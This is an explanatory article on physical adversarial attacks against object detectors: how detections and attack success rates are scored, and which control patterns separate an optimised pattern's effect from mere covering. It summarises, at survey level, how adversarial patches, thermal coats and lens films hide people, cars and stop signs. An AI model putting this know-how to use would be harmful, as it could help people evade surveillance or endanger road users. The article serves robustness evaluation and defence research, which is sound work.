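# Control patterns and fair comparison in tests of physical adversarial attacks on object detectors

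## Physical attacks on object detectors and how they are scored

An object detector is a computer-vision model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as person or car, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, surveillance systems and robots use these models. A physical adversarial attack changes the look of a real object, usually with a printed patch or a painted texture, so that a detector misses the object in camera images. A digital attack instead alters the pixels of the image itself. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, consider physical attacks the more realistic threat because the attacker needs no access to the camera or the software behind it.

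Early physical attacks on detectors used stop signs, which all look much alike. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) instead targeted the detection of people, who differ in build, clothing and pose. They optimised a patch of about 40 by 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) selected 23 attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs for a single benchmark, *PADetBench*.

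In most of this work, the evidence is a camera or simulator image in which an object carries the pattern and the detector returns no box for that object. How much one can conclude from this depends on how the detector produces its boxes and how the researchers count a miss.

### From an image to a list of boxes

The second version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, computes a grid of 13 by 13 cells for an input of 416 by 416 pixels and predicts five boxes in each cell, according to *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023). That makes 845 candidate boxes for every image, even one with no objects in it. Each candidate has a position, a width and a height, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and one score for each class. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch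 Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the final confidence as the product of the objectness score and the class score, so a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.72 as a person.

Two filters then reduce the number of candidate boxes. The first removes every box with confidence below a fixed threshold. The second, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates, since several boxes usually cover the same object. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes until none are left to check.

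A detector misses an object when all of the object's candidate boxes score below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a person whose best box drops from 0.52 to 0.48 disappears from the output, and so does a person whose best box drops to 0.01. Small changes in light or distance can cause the first drop without any attack.

Cao and colleagues point out that lowering the score of the best box can also let a worse-fitting box with moderate confidence survive the second filter in its place. The detector still reports a person, but the box covers only part of the body.

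Some detectors work differently. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) separates one-stage detectors such as YOLO from two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose a modest number of promising regions and then classify each region and adjust its box. Both types end with non-maximum suppression. Some newer models skip parts of the sequence. *TACO* (2024), a paper on camouflage patterns for trucks, explains that YOLOv8 has no objectness score and outputs class scores directly. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, report that most detectors built on convolutional networks still need non-maximum suppression, but that YOLO26 can run without it. Sapkota and Karkee (2025), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, a review they updated in September 2026, report that the small versions of YOLO27 offer the same choice, while the larger versions predict their final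 boxes directly.

These detectors differ in what a researcher testing patterns can measure. They can record a fall in objectness on YOLOv2 but not on YOLOv8, which has no objectness score. They can check whether a final box covers the object on all of the detectors.

### Patches and textures

A patch is a flat pattern that covers part of an object or lies beside it. A texture covers most or all of an object's surface, such as a car's paint or the cloth of a garment, and leaves a detector little to use except the object's shape and surroundings. Patches are easier to make, since the attacker only has to print one and attach it, but Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, note that a patch works only from certain directions. They add that pasting a flat patch into a picture misrepresents how it would look on a curved object. Textures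 avoid some of these problems. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) cites a design that repeats its pattern over a whole T-shirt, so that some of it faces the camera from any side. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes shirts and trousers made from cloth printed with a texture.

Both kinds of pattern are computed in a similar way. The detector stays fixed while an algorithm adjusts the pattern to lower the score that the detector gives to the object carrying it. A pattern that works in only one picture is of little use outdoors, so the algorithm lowers the average score over many random changes of angle, size and light, a method called expectation over transformation. The algorithm often includes two penalties as well. The non-printability score rises as the pattern's colours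 move away from those a printer can produce. Total variation rises with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it favours smooth shapes over rough detail that a camera may fail to capture. In the tests in *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026), random changes that respected the geometry of the scene widened the range of views in which a patch worked, while the two penalties mainly affected how printable and how smooth it was. An algorithm that averages over photographs of many different people, as the one in Thys and colleagues does, produces a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern meant for any wearer.

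A pattern optimised on one detector may be much less effective against another. Strictly, a white-box attacker knows the detector's architecture and parameters and a black-box attacker does not. When an attacker computes a pattern on one model and then tries it on a second, Guesmi and colleagues call the attack grey-box, while Cao and colleagues count it as black-box. For tests of patterns, it is simpler and more useful to call a test white-box if it uses the detector on which the researchers optimised the pattern, and black-box if it uses a different one.

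Patches can be much less effective on detectors other than the one they were optimised for. Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) optimised 280 patches and tested them on 28 detectors. Patches from larger models generally transferred better than patches from smaller ones, and patches from two of the model families had little effect on any other detector.

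### Precision, recall and average precision

Scoring starts from a list of true boxes, one for each real object in the test images. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits a true one. It is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together, so a perfect fit has an IoU of 1 and two boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. A predicted box of the right class is a true positive (TP) if its IoU with a real object reaches a set value, usually 0.5. Any other predicted box is a false positive (FP), and a real object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). From these counts come

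$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both change with the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) summarizes them across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP.

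Two papers that report AP may have calculated it differently. Terven and Cordova-Esparza compare the rules of two standard image datasets. The older one, PASCAL VOC, samples the precision-recall curve at 11 points. COCO samples it at 101 points and usually averages the result over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95.

An invented example shows how the scores work. Five people stand apart from one another, first in ordinary clothes (the clean condition) and then each with an optimised patch. The detector also puts a low-confidence box on a lamp post.

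| Box lies on | Clean condition: confidence (IoU) | Optimised patch: confidence (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.95 (0.85) | 0.85 (0.80) |
| Person 2 | 0.90 (0.80) | 0.70 (0.40) |
| Person 3 | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.40 (0.70) |
| Person 4 | 0.60 (0.70) | 0.20 (0.65) |
| Person 5 | 0.30 (0.60) | no box |
| Lamp post | 0.45 (0) | 0.45 (0) |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the clean condition has four true positives and no false positives. Precision is 100% and recall is 80%, because the detector misses person 5 even without a patch. With the patches on, two boxes pass the threshold. The box on person 1 is a true positive, but the box on person 2 covers only the head and chest, and its IoU of 0.4 is too low to count as a match. Precision falls to 50% and recall to 20%.

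AP falls from 0.97 to 0.44 (taking, as is usual, the best precision at each level of recall or any higher one). It falls less than recall does because it still counts the boxes on persons 3 and 4, which score below the threshold and would never be output by a system running at 0.5. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out that researchers evaluate detectors over a range of thresholds, but anyone who deploys one has to choose a single threshold.

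### Attack success rate

The figure in an attack paper's abstract is often an attack success rate (ASR), and this has no single definition. Cao and colleagues give a common version for physical tests, the share of real objects that the detector fails to match:

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{TP}{\text{number of real objects}}.$$

In the example this is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* uses a similar rule for its photographs of people in printed clothes, counting the attack as successful if no person box has an IoU above 0.5.

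Lian and colleagues instead use a relative fall, 1 − *M*(attack)/*M*(clean), where *M* is any detection score the researcher chooses. The same boxes give a fall of 75% (1 − 20/80) when *M* is recall and 54% when it is AP.

Cao and colleagues think that the first version overstates the danger on a road, because a car would still brake for person 2. Their stricter measure counts a real person as undetected only if no predicted box touches them. It also counts images instead of people. The attack succeeds on an image if at least one person in it is undetected, and images in which the detector finds nobody to begin with are excluded. If all five people in the example share one photograph, the attack succeeds in 100% of images. If each has a separate photograph, person 5's is excluded and the attack succeeds in two of the remaining four, or 50%. The same set of detections can therefore give an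 ASR of 50, 54, 75, 80 or 100%, so a reader has to check the formulas before comparing two papers.

### The question behind a control

Under any formula, some misses may have nothing to do with the attack. The 80% above counts all four missed people as successes for the patch, although the detector also missed person 5 in ordinary clothes. Yuan and Zhang correct for this with "attack gain", which is the ASR with the patch minus the failure rate in the same views without it, here 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Repeating the same view with and without the patch is easy in rendered images but awkward with a real camera. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) does not compare results image by image for its printed patches, because perfectly matched pairs of clean and patched images are hard to capture from the air.

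Even after the clean misses are subtracted, the result still includes the effect of holding any square in front of a person. Suppose that a patch of random colours, of the same size and in the same place, lowers person 4's best box from 0.60 to 0.45 and leaves persons 1 to 3 detected. Only the misses of persons 2 and 3 then count as evidence for the optimised pattern, because the random patch also causes the miss of person 4. Recall is 60% with the random patch and 20% with the optimised one, so the pattern-specific drop is 40 points, although the ASR was 80%.

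For every missed object, a control should establish whether the detector would have missed it anyway, or with any pattern of that size on it. Thys and colleagues ran a control of this kind. At a threshold of 0.4, recall was 100% on the unmodified photographs, 87.14% with a patch of random noise and 26.46% with their best patch. The 100% is true by construction, because they used the detector's own output on the unmodified photographs as the list of true boxes, which excluded anyone the detector missed in those photographs. The best patch lowered recall by roughly 74 points, and the noise patch alone lowered it by about 13. The other 61 points can reasonably be attributed to the optimised pattern, but only because the noise patch went through the same test.

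## What each control pattern can rule out

The subtraction that separated the effect of the noise patch from that of the optimised one in Thys and colleagues' test works for any detection score *M*, such as recall or AP, and for any control pattern in the same views:

$$\text{total drop} = M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{attack})$$

$$\text{covering drop} = M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{control})$$

$$\text{pattern-specific drop} = M(\text{control}) - M(\text{attack})$$

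The covering drop and the pattern-specific drop always add up to the total drop. The name "covering drop" is strictly accurate only when the control is a plain patch, which does little except cover part of the object. With a busier control, the covering drop also includes any drop caused by the control's own colours and shapes.

Suppose a detector finds a car in 180 of 200 views, a clean recall of 90%. With an optimised panel on the car's side, recall falls to 20%, a total drop of 70 percentage points. A researcher then repeats the 200 views with four other panels of the same size in the same place.

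| Control panel | Recall | Covering drop (points) | Pattern-specific drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military camouflage | 86% | 4 | 66 |
| Plain white | 84% | 6 | 64 |
| Random pixels | 82% | 8 | 62 |
| Random blocks of colour | 55% | 35 | 35 |

The pattern-specific drop is 66 or 35 points, depending on the control, and both figures are correct. Each control shares some properties with the optimised panel, such as its size, its position or the coarseness of its shapes. The pattern-specific drop measures the effect of the properties that the control does not share.

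### The unmodified object

The clean condition rules out the simplest rival explanation, that the object was hard to detect in that view anyway. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed 36 squares of aerogel, an insulating material, inside a coat. The squares appear dark in thermal images, and an algorithm chose their positions and angles. Volunteers wearing the coat turned on the spot in front of a thermal camera. The YOLOv9 detector missed them in 80.11% of cases indoors and 76.85% outdoors. When they wore ordinary clothes, it missed them in 7.12% and 8.38% of cases, so difficult views can account for only about a tenth of the misses. The attack gain that Yuan and Zhang calculate corrects only for misses in the clean condition.

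The clean condition can reveal difficult views only if the list of true objects comes from somewhere other than the detector. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier project on a thermal shirt, pasted patterns into photographs and, like Thys and colleagues, used the detector's output as the list of true objects. For its filmed test, the team marked the people by hand, and ordinary clothing lowered AP by 4.0% in that test.

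### Plain patches

A white or grey patch of the same size in the same place shows how much of the drop comes from covering the object. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, built this control into their definition of ASR. Their patch does not have to lie on an object, since its purpose is to suppress every detection in the image. For each image they count the objects that the detector finds with the optimised patch and with a white patch in the same position:

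$$\text{ASR} = \text{mean over images of } \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{N_{\text{optimised}}}{N_{\text{white}}}\right).$$

An object that disappears behind either patch drops out of both counts. Replacing white with other colours made no significant difference.

Covering part of an object can also make a detection fail when the model still draws a box. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, put a grey square over the middle of each person and required an IoU of at least 0.5. The square caused the most failures in models that normally draw tight boxes, because their boxes lost too much overlap with the true one, while looser boxes still met the threshold. A raw ASR would therefore make the most precise models look the most vulnerable.

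*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) found that greyscale patches lowered detection only slightly, which it attributes to occlusion. But a plain pattern is not neutral on a thermal camera. The equivalent of a blank patch there is a completely insulated area, which looks black where a body should look warm. Zhu and colleagues found that such a patch lowered AP by 30.1% when pasted into images, and that a fully insulated shirt lowered it by 22.8% on film. Some of that loss probably comes from the unusual temperature rather than from occlusion.

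A plain patch also has no internal edges or contrast. If the optimised patch beats it, any busy pattern might have done the same.

### Random pixels and distance

Random-pixel controls are meant to test whether strong contrast and colour can affect the detector without any optimisation. However, the contrast may never reach the detector.

When a camera is far from a printed pattern of independent random pixels, the pattern looks like slightly uneven grey, because each image pixel records roughly the average of many pattern pixels. Averaging a square of *k* by *k* pattern pixels divides their standard deviation by *k*. Liang and colleagues optimise patches of 160 by 160 pixels and shrink each one to half the shorter side of the person's box. On a person 60 pixels wide, the patch is 30 pixels wide, so each image pixel covers about 28 patch pixels. If the patch held random values between 0 and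 255, averaging would reduce their standard deviation from about 74 to about 14. Lens blur, movement and ink spread smooth a real print further. Liang and colleagues used a plain grey control, so this smoothing of random patterns does not affect their results.

At distances where the camera cannot resolve fine noise, a patch of it looks like little more than a grey patch. It can still rule out covering part of the object as the explanation for a missed detection, but it cannot rule out the effect of a busy pattern, because no such pattern reached the detector.

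People who raise this objection usually add that optimised patterns consist of large blobs, which survive the averaging. This is often true, because the penalty on total variation favours smooth shapes, but Liang and colleagues describe the patches they optimised against detectors as high-frequency patterns, meaning that their colours change over short distances. Fine noise is a reasonable match for such patches, because both lose contrast in the same way.

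Two experiments with thermal patterns show that coarseness matters, although neither varied the coarseness of a random control. The shirt's optimised pattern, which looks like a QR code, lowered AP by 64.9% with 10 black or white cells to a side, 87.7% with 20 and 83.4% with 50. For the coat, 36 optimised squares of 2 cm made the detector miss 51.30% of rendered people, compared with 86.38% for squares of 6 cm and 78.12% for squares of 12 cm. The 2 cm squares also covered only a ninth of the area of the 6 cm ones, so the coat result does not separate the effect of coarseness from that of area.

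Results in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) fit the idea that cameras weaken random patterns. In rendered images, clothes with a random pattern raised the miss rates of two detectors from below 1% to 15.6% and 12.0%. In filmed real scenes, the random pattern made almost no difference. The same two detectors missed 15.6% and 21.5% of people in random clothes, and 15.2% and 19.6% of people in ordinary ones. Blurring by the camera would produce this result, but so might other differences between the renders and the real scenes, where the detectors already missed many people in ordinary clothes.

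### Random shapes of the same coarseness

A better test of whether any unusual pattern would do uses random shapes that the camera can resolve. The most closely matched control among these experiments is a second coat from Zhu and colleagues, with 36 aerogel squares placed at random. Indoors, the detector missed 26.53% of people wearing this coat, compared with 7.12% in ordinary clothes and 80.11% in the optimised coat. The covering drop is therefore 19 points and the pattern-specific drop is 54. Since the two coats have the same material and the same number and size of squares, the 54 points come from the arrangement.

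The algorithm that placed the optimised squares penalised squares that were close together, so the random squares may overlap more and leave a smaller dark area. In rendered images, however, the optimised pattern reached an ASR of 72.66% without that penalty, compared with 38.19% for the random squares. Overlap is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The shirt experiment shows how much the choice of control can change the pattern-specific drop. In the pasted images, AP fell by 30.1% with the blank pattern, 57.9% with a random code and 87.7% with the optimised code. The pattern-specific drop was 58 points against the blank pattern but 30 against the random code. The two controls were much closer on film, where AP fell by 22.8% with the blank pattern, 28.3% with the random code and 64.6% with the optimised code. The pattern-specific drop there was 42 points against the blank pattern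 and 36 against the random code.

Random patterns also vary in strength, and Zhu and colleagues made only one random shirt, which may have been unusually weak or strong. An algorithm that tries many arrangements and keeps the best has an advantage over a single random arrangement, even if it has learned little about the detector. Testing several random patterns and reporting their range, including the best, would address both problems.

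### Does matching colour, frequency and area solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to match the control to the attack in range of colours, area and spatial frequencies (how finely a pattern alternates between light and dark).

The control pattern has to cover the same area as the optimised pattern. In the renders of the coat, 36 random squares produced an attack success rate of 38.19%, while 6 optimised squares produced 22.38% and 12 produced 50.32%. A researcher who compared 6 optimised squares with 36 random ones would conclude that optimisation makes the attack worse.

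Scrambling an optimised pattern keeps its colours and area exactly. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a digital version of this control, using changes to the whole image that are too faint for people to see. On one version of Faster R-CNN, the optimised changes reduced mAP from a clean score of 69.14% to 5.92%. After the same changes were randomly permuted, mAP was 68.68%. Scrambling removed nearly all of the effect on all four detectors, which shows that the effect depended on the arrangement of the values and not on their size alone. A visible patch would still cover part of the object after scrambling, so its control score would be further from the clean score.

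Scrambling the individual pixels of a printed pattern breaks up its large shapes and turns the control back into fine noise. Shuffling larger tiles avoids this if the camera can resolve the tiles. Another method splits the pattern into waves of different spatial frequencies, keeps the strength of each wave and shifts its position at random. The result has the same mix of coarse and fine detail but none of the original shapes. Its colours usually need adjusting afterwards, which slightly changes that mix.

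A control can also keep the entire pattern and change only its position. Pavlitskaya and colleagues optimised a patch for one fixed position, where its ASR was 95%. Moving it by as little as one pixel cut the ASR to around 18%. The moved patch has the same colours, area, shapes and frequencies, so the attack must have depended on exact alignment with the image. This makes it impractical outdoors, where nobody can place a pattern to the nearest camera pixel.

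An attack can include the patch's position as well as its pattern, if an algorithm chooses where the patch goes. *InfraPatch* (2026), which concerns models that interpret infrared images and text together, tests the two separately. It compares the full attack with an optimised patch in a random place, to test the choice of position, and with unoptimised patches of equal area, to test the pattern.

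Matching therefore solves the problem of fine noise, provided that the researcher checks the match in the image that reaches the detector as well as in the pattern file. The control is still not neutral, because if the algorithm chose colours that impair detection and the control copies them, their effect counts towards the covering drop instead of the pattern-specific drop. A closely matched control therefore tests whether the arrangement matters. With a looser control, the pattern-specific drop also includes the effects of the algorithm's choice of colours and coarseness. Matching also leaves out recognisable content, such as a face or an animal in the pattern.

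### Ordinary designs and starting pictures

Naive patterns such as military camouflage test whether an ordinary change of appearance is enough to fool a detector. In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) rendered people in their original clothes, in army camouflage with a pilot's cap and snow goggles, and in clothes with natural pictures on them. One version of Faster R-CNN correctly classified a standing person in 98% of views with the original clothes, 97% with the camouflage and 96% with the natural pictures. With optimised patterns on eight areas of the clothing and accessories, the figure was 7%.

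Comparing an adversarial pattern with military camouflage and with pictures printed on clothes rules out the idea that camouflage or decorated clothing in general would hide the person. Camouflage is an easy control to beat because it was designed to deceive people at a distance, and a detector may have seen soldiers in its training photographs. The pictures are a more informative control because they add varied shapes and colours to the clothes. Vehicle tests also use naive textures as controls, and the results depend on the simulator and the detector.

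Many attacks begin with an ordinary picture and change it step by step, so the unchanged picture can serve as another control. *3D Invisible Cloak* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2020) started from a picture of an orange teddy bear and pasted the original picture and the finished patch onto 602 people whom YOLOv2 could detect without a patch. The original picture hid 9.38% of them and the patch hid 84.81%. The low figure for the original picture shows that a teddy bear alone is not enough to produce the patch's effect. This control is useful because the detector often labelled the finished patches "teddy bear", so the bear might conceivably have caused it to miss the person.

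The starting picture did affect how well the optimisation worked. Patches that Xue and colleagues optimised from ten random images had an average ASR of only 54.27%. The bear was nearly harmless by itself but was a much better starting point than noise, so its contribution appears only in combination with the optimisation. Subtracting one ASR from another cannot divide this joint effect between the picture and the optimisation.

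An unoptimised picture with recognisable content can do more harm than an optimised attack. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reports this for a model that controls a robot from camera images, rather than for an object detector. A plain picture of a robot gripper lowered the model's success rate to 30.4% in one setting and 4.4% in another, while an optimised attack lowered it to 46.8% and 26.0%.

### Universal patterns and patterns made for other detectors

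The strongest controls are themselves attacks. They test whether it helps to optimise for this particular object or this particular detector.

A universal perturbation was originally a single set of pixel changes that fools a model on many different images. Huang and colleagues extended the idea to physical objects with what they call an "instance-agnostic" pattern, one that had to work on every member of a category. They computed it from 200 images of different people. Earlier physical attacks often used a pattern computed for one object, such as a particular stop sign or car.

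A universal pattern serves as a control for any pattern said to be tailored to one object. If a universal car pattern hides a particular car just as well as a pattern computed for that car does, the tailoring has added nothing. The comparison cannot show whether optimisation in general works, because both patterns were optimised.

A pattern made for another detector can serve as a control in the same way. Huang and colleagues computed patterns on two versions of Faster R-CNN that extract image features with different networks, and tested each pattern on both versions.

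| Tested version | Original clothes | Pattern made for the other version | Pattern made for this version | Gain from using the right version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95% | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
| ResNet-101 | 99% | 78% | 6% | 72 points |

The percentages are the share of views in which the detector recognised a walking person. Optimising for the right version added little on VGG-16 but accounted for most of the effect on ResNet-101. The range was wider still in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, where patterns made for another detector had an attack success rate from 0.4% to 99.0%, depending on the pair of detectors.

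A high miss rate with this control may mean that the two detectors share a weakness, so it does not show that any pattern would work. A low miss rate is hard to interpret without also testing a random pattern. The thermal code that Zhu and colleagues optimised on YOLOv3 lowered the AP of three other detectors by 13.7%, 25.3% and 32.7%. A random code lowered the AP of YOLOv3 itself by 57.9%, so the smaller drops on the other detectors could be entirely due to effects that any such code would have.

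### When a control is near the floor or ceiling

Subtraction works poorly when the control alone leaves a low score. If a control has already reduced recall to 20%, the pattern-specific drop cannot exceed 20 percentage points, however effective the attack is. Liang and colleagues therefore use a conditional attack success rate (ASR). They keep only the images in which the model still detects the person behind the grey square, and count how many of these detections the optimised patch removes.

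The pattern-specific drop and the conditional ASR can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose that, for both attacks, every view where the person is detected with the attack pattern is also one where the person is detected with the control. If recall is 20% with the control and 2% with the attack, the drop is 18 points and the conditional ASR is 90%. If recall is 90% with the control and 45% with the attack, the drop is 45 points but the conditional ASR is only 50%.

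The conditional measure requires a record for each view, not just average scores. Suppose that a detector finds the object in 50 of 100 views with the control and in 20 with the attack, but only 15 views are in both groups. The attack has removed 35 of the 50 detections, so the conditional ASR is 70%. Calculating it from the averages would give 60%. The measure also discards the views in which covering alone hid the object, and these views differ between models. In a set of 999 street images, only 305 remained for one of the models that Liang and colleagues tested.

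The opposite problem arises when the detector starts out with high confidence. A control pattern may cut the confidence of a detection from 0.95 to 0.60 without pushing it below a threshold of 0.5, so covering the object causes no drop in recall. The object may then be much easier to hide from the detector with a slightly stronger pattern.

The choice of metric can change which part of the drop is larger. For a patch pasted onto car roofs, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* reports an mAP of 56.22% without a patch, 20.01% with a random one and 5.98% with an optimised one. Covering the roof therefore accounts for 36 points of the drop and the optimised pattern for another 14. Measured by objectness, the random patch caused an average reduction of 29.06% and the optimised patch 72.59%, so the optimised pattern accounts for the larger part. For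 this patch, only the objectness figures support the paper's conclusion that the optimised patterns are the main cause of the lost performance.

### Total drop or pattern-specific drop?

There is a serious argument against giving controls so much weight. An attacker who wants to hide a car cares how much detection drops, regardless of whether an algorithm designed the pattern. If random blocks of colour hide the car, the detector has a weakness that is arguably more worrying than vulnerability to optimised patterns, because anyone can paint random blocks without a copy of the model or any skill in optimisation.

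An experiment with patterns on a camera lens partly supports this argument. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) optimised a transparent film with eight coloured shapes to hide stop signs while leaving other objects detectable. They compared the film with three controls by recording driving videos shown on a screen.

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
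|---|---|---|
| Optimised shapes | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random shapes | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Plain red and cyan films hid more than twice as many stop signs as the optimised film, but they also hid most other objects, much as blocking the lens would. A plain film would suit an attacker who wanted to hide signs and didn't care about other objects, and Zolfi and colleagues did use a red one to hide a stop sign from a Tesla's driver-assistance system. Compared with random shapes, the optimised film hid 22 percentage points more of the stop signs but only 2 points more of the other objects. Optimisation therefore made the attack selective, which the total drop in stop-sign detection would not show on its own.

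The total drop in detection measures how exposed a detector is to a certain object in certain views. It is not enough to support a claim that an algorithm has found a special weakness, or that one algorithm is better than another, because a plain panel might cause much of the drop. The choice of defence also depends on what causes the drop. If random patterns hide cars, it makes sense to train the detector on more partly covered and oddly painted cars, while a filter that looks for optimised patches would miss the problem.

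Researchers can serve both purposes by publishing the clean, control and attack scores separately, but not by publishing a single corrected figure. For example, the attack success rate (ASR) that Pavlitskaya and colleagues use leaves out every object that the white patch hides, so a reader cannot calculate from it how many objects disappeared in total.

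## What must be identical for a comparison to be valid

Clean, control and attack scores are comparable only if the pattern is the only difference between the sets of images. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, list what else can change when a person carries a patch past a camera: pose, clothing, scene, light, and the position, size and angle of the patch. They consider these so hard to control all at once that they replaced people with cardboard figures and paper patches with a screen. Other differences can arise inside the camera and the software. The table traces a pattern from its file to its score.

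| Step | What to keep equal | A mismatch that flatters the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Area and placement | Size, position and angle on the object | The optimised patch is larger than the control |
| Mapping onto the surface | Stretching, folds and number of repeats | The control repeats more often, so its shapes are smaller and blur sooner |
| Interpolation | Method of enlarging or shrinking the pattern | The method smooths the control but leaves the optimised pattern sharp |
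| Light and shadow | Brightness, colour, direction, shadows, gloss of the material | The attack images are darker |
| Camera position | Distance, height and angle | The attack images include more side views |
| Camera processing | Device, exposure, colour settings, compression | The attack images come from a camera whose pictures the detector handles badly |
| Image resizing | Cropping and input size | The control images have a closer crop, so the object looks larger |
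| Detector | Exact weights and software version | The control scores come from a better-trained copy |
| Scoring | List of true boxes, confidence and overlap thresholds | The attack images have to meet a stricter overlap rule |

The reverse of each mismatch would hide a real effect.

### From the file to the object

Small differences in patch size matter because area grows with the square of the side. *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* sets every patch in its comparison to 0.2 times the person's height. A patch at 0.25 times the height would cover 56% more area.

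A comparison can still be unfair when every pattern covers the same area. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on clothing meant to hide people from drones, compared a full-body texture with older attacks, including the patch by Thys and colleagues. To equalize the area, it repeated each patch across the whole garment. But Thys and colleagues designed their patch as a single square in front of the body, and it may not work as well when repeated. The repeated version hid people from Faster R-CNN in about 3% of images, which is weak evidence about how well the original patch works.

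Both patterns must also be mapped onto the surface in the same way. Rendering software stores this mapping as texture coordinates, which link each point on the object to a point in the pattern file. Two patterns with the same coordinates stretch and fold in the same places. If the control repeats four times across a car door and the optimised pattern only once, the control's shapes may be a quarter as wide and would then blur into grey at a shorter distance.

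The optimised patch and the noise control must be resized with the same method, because methods differ in how they calculate the new pixel values. The simplest, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies the closest original pixel. Another averages all the original pixels that fall within each new one, which weakens fine random noise just as a distant camera does. A researcher who copied pixels for the optimised patch and averaged them for the noise control would be comparing a sharp pattern with an almost plain grey one.

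Using the same method for both patterns makes the comparison fair, but not necessarily realistic. In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues printed images, photographed them at seven distances from 4 to 40 m, and tried to reproduce the photographs digitally. When they only shrank the images, the error grew with distance from about 0.11 to 0.16. It stayed near 0.11 when they also simulated haze, blur inside the camera and the filters that cameras apply to colour and sharpness. A printed patch optimised with shrinking alone had an average ASR of 22% across distances, compared with 65% for one optimised with the fuller simulation. A test that only shrinks its patterns could therefore rank two patterns differently from a test with real photographs.

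### Light and shadow

A shadow alone can make a model fail. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) darkened a triangle on photographs of road signs, using an algorithm to choose its position. The shaded part kept 43% of its lightness, the average for shadows in a standard dataset. Two classifiers, models that label an object without having to locate it in the image, misclassified 98.23% and 90.47% of the signs. With a fainter shadow that kept 70% of the lightness, they misclassified 73% and 67%.

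Shadows move fast enough to be a problem for any outdoor test. Zhong and colleagues simulated a fixed piece of cardboard that cast a shadow on a sign with a speed limit of 30. The classifier read the sign correctly until 8:28:07 a.m., then as 80 and later as 20, and correctly again after 8:30:52. A researcher could easily take three minutes to replace one printed pattern with another. An accidental shadow would probably do less harm than this one, which an algorithm placed.

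The size of the problem depends on the model. *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) proposes defending sign classifiers by adding a map of locally bright and dark areas to the image. Shadows and glare can also weaken an attack by reducing the pattern's contrast. *ACTIVE* (2023), a paper on adversarial car textures, suggests that reflections from metallic paint can hide a texture. The control and the optimised pattern should therefore be made with the same paint, paper or cloth and tested in the same light.

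### Camera position

In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers without changing the object. They made digital copies of 100 objects, rendered them from new camera positions and showed the images to two classifiers that were right on about 80% of ordinary views. A random search over a wide range of positions and angles caused errors in 54% and 48% of cases. When an algorithm chose the range of views, the error rates were between 82% and 92%. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) made classifiers more robust by training them on such views.

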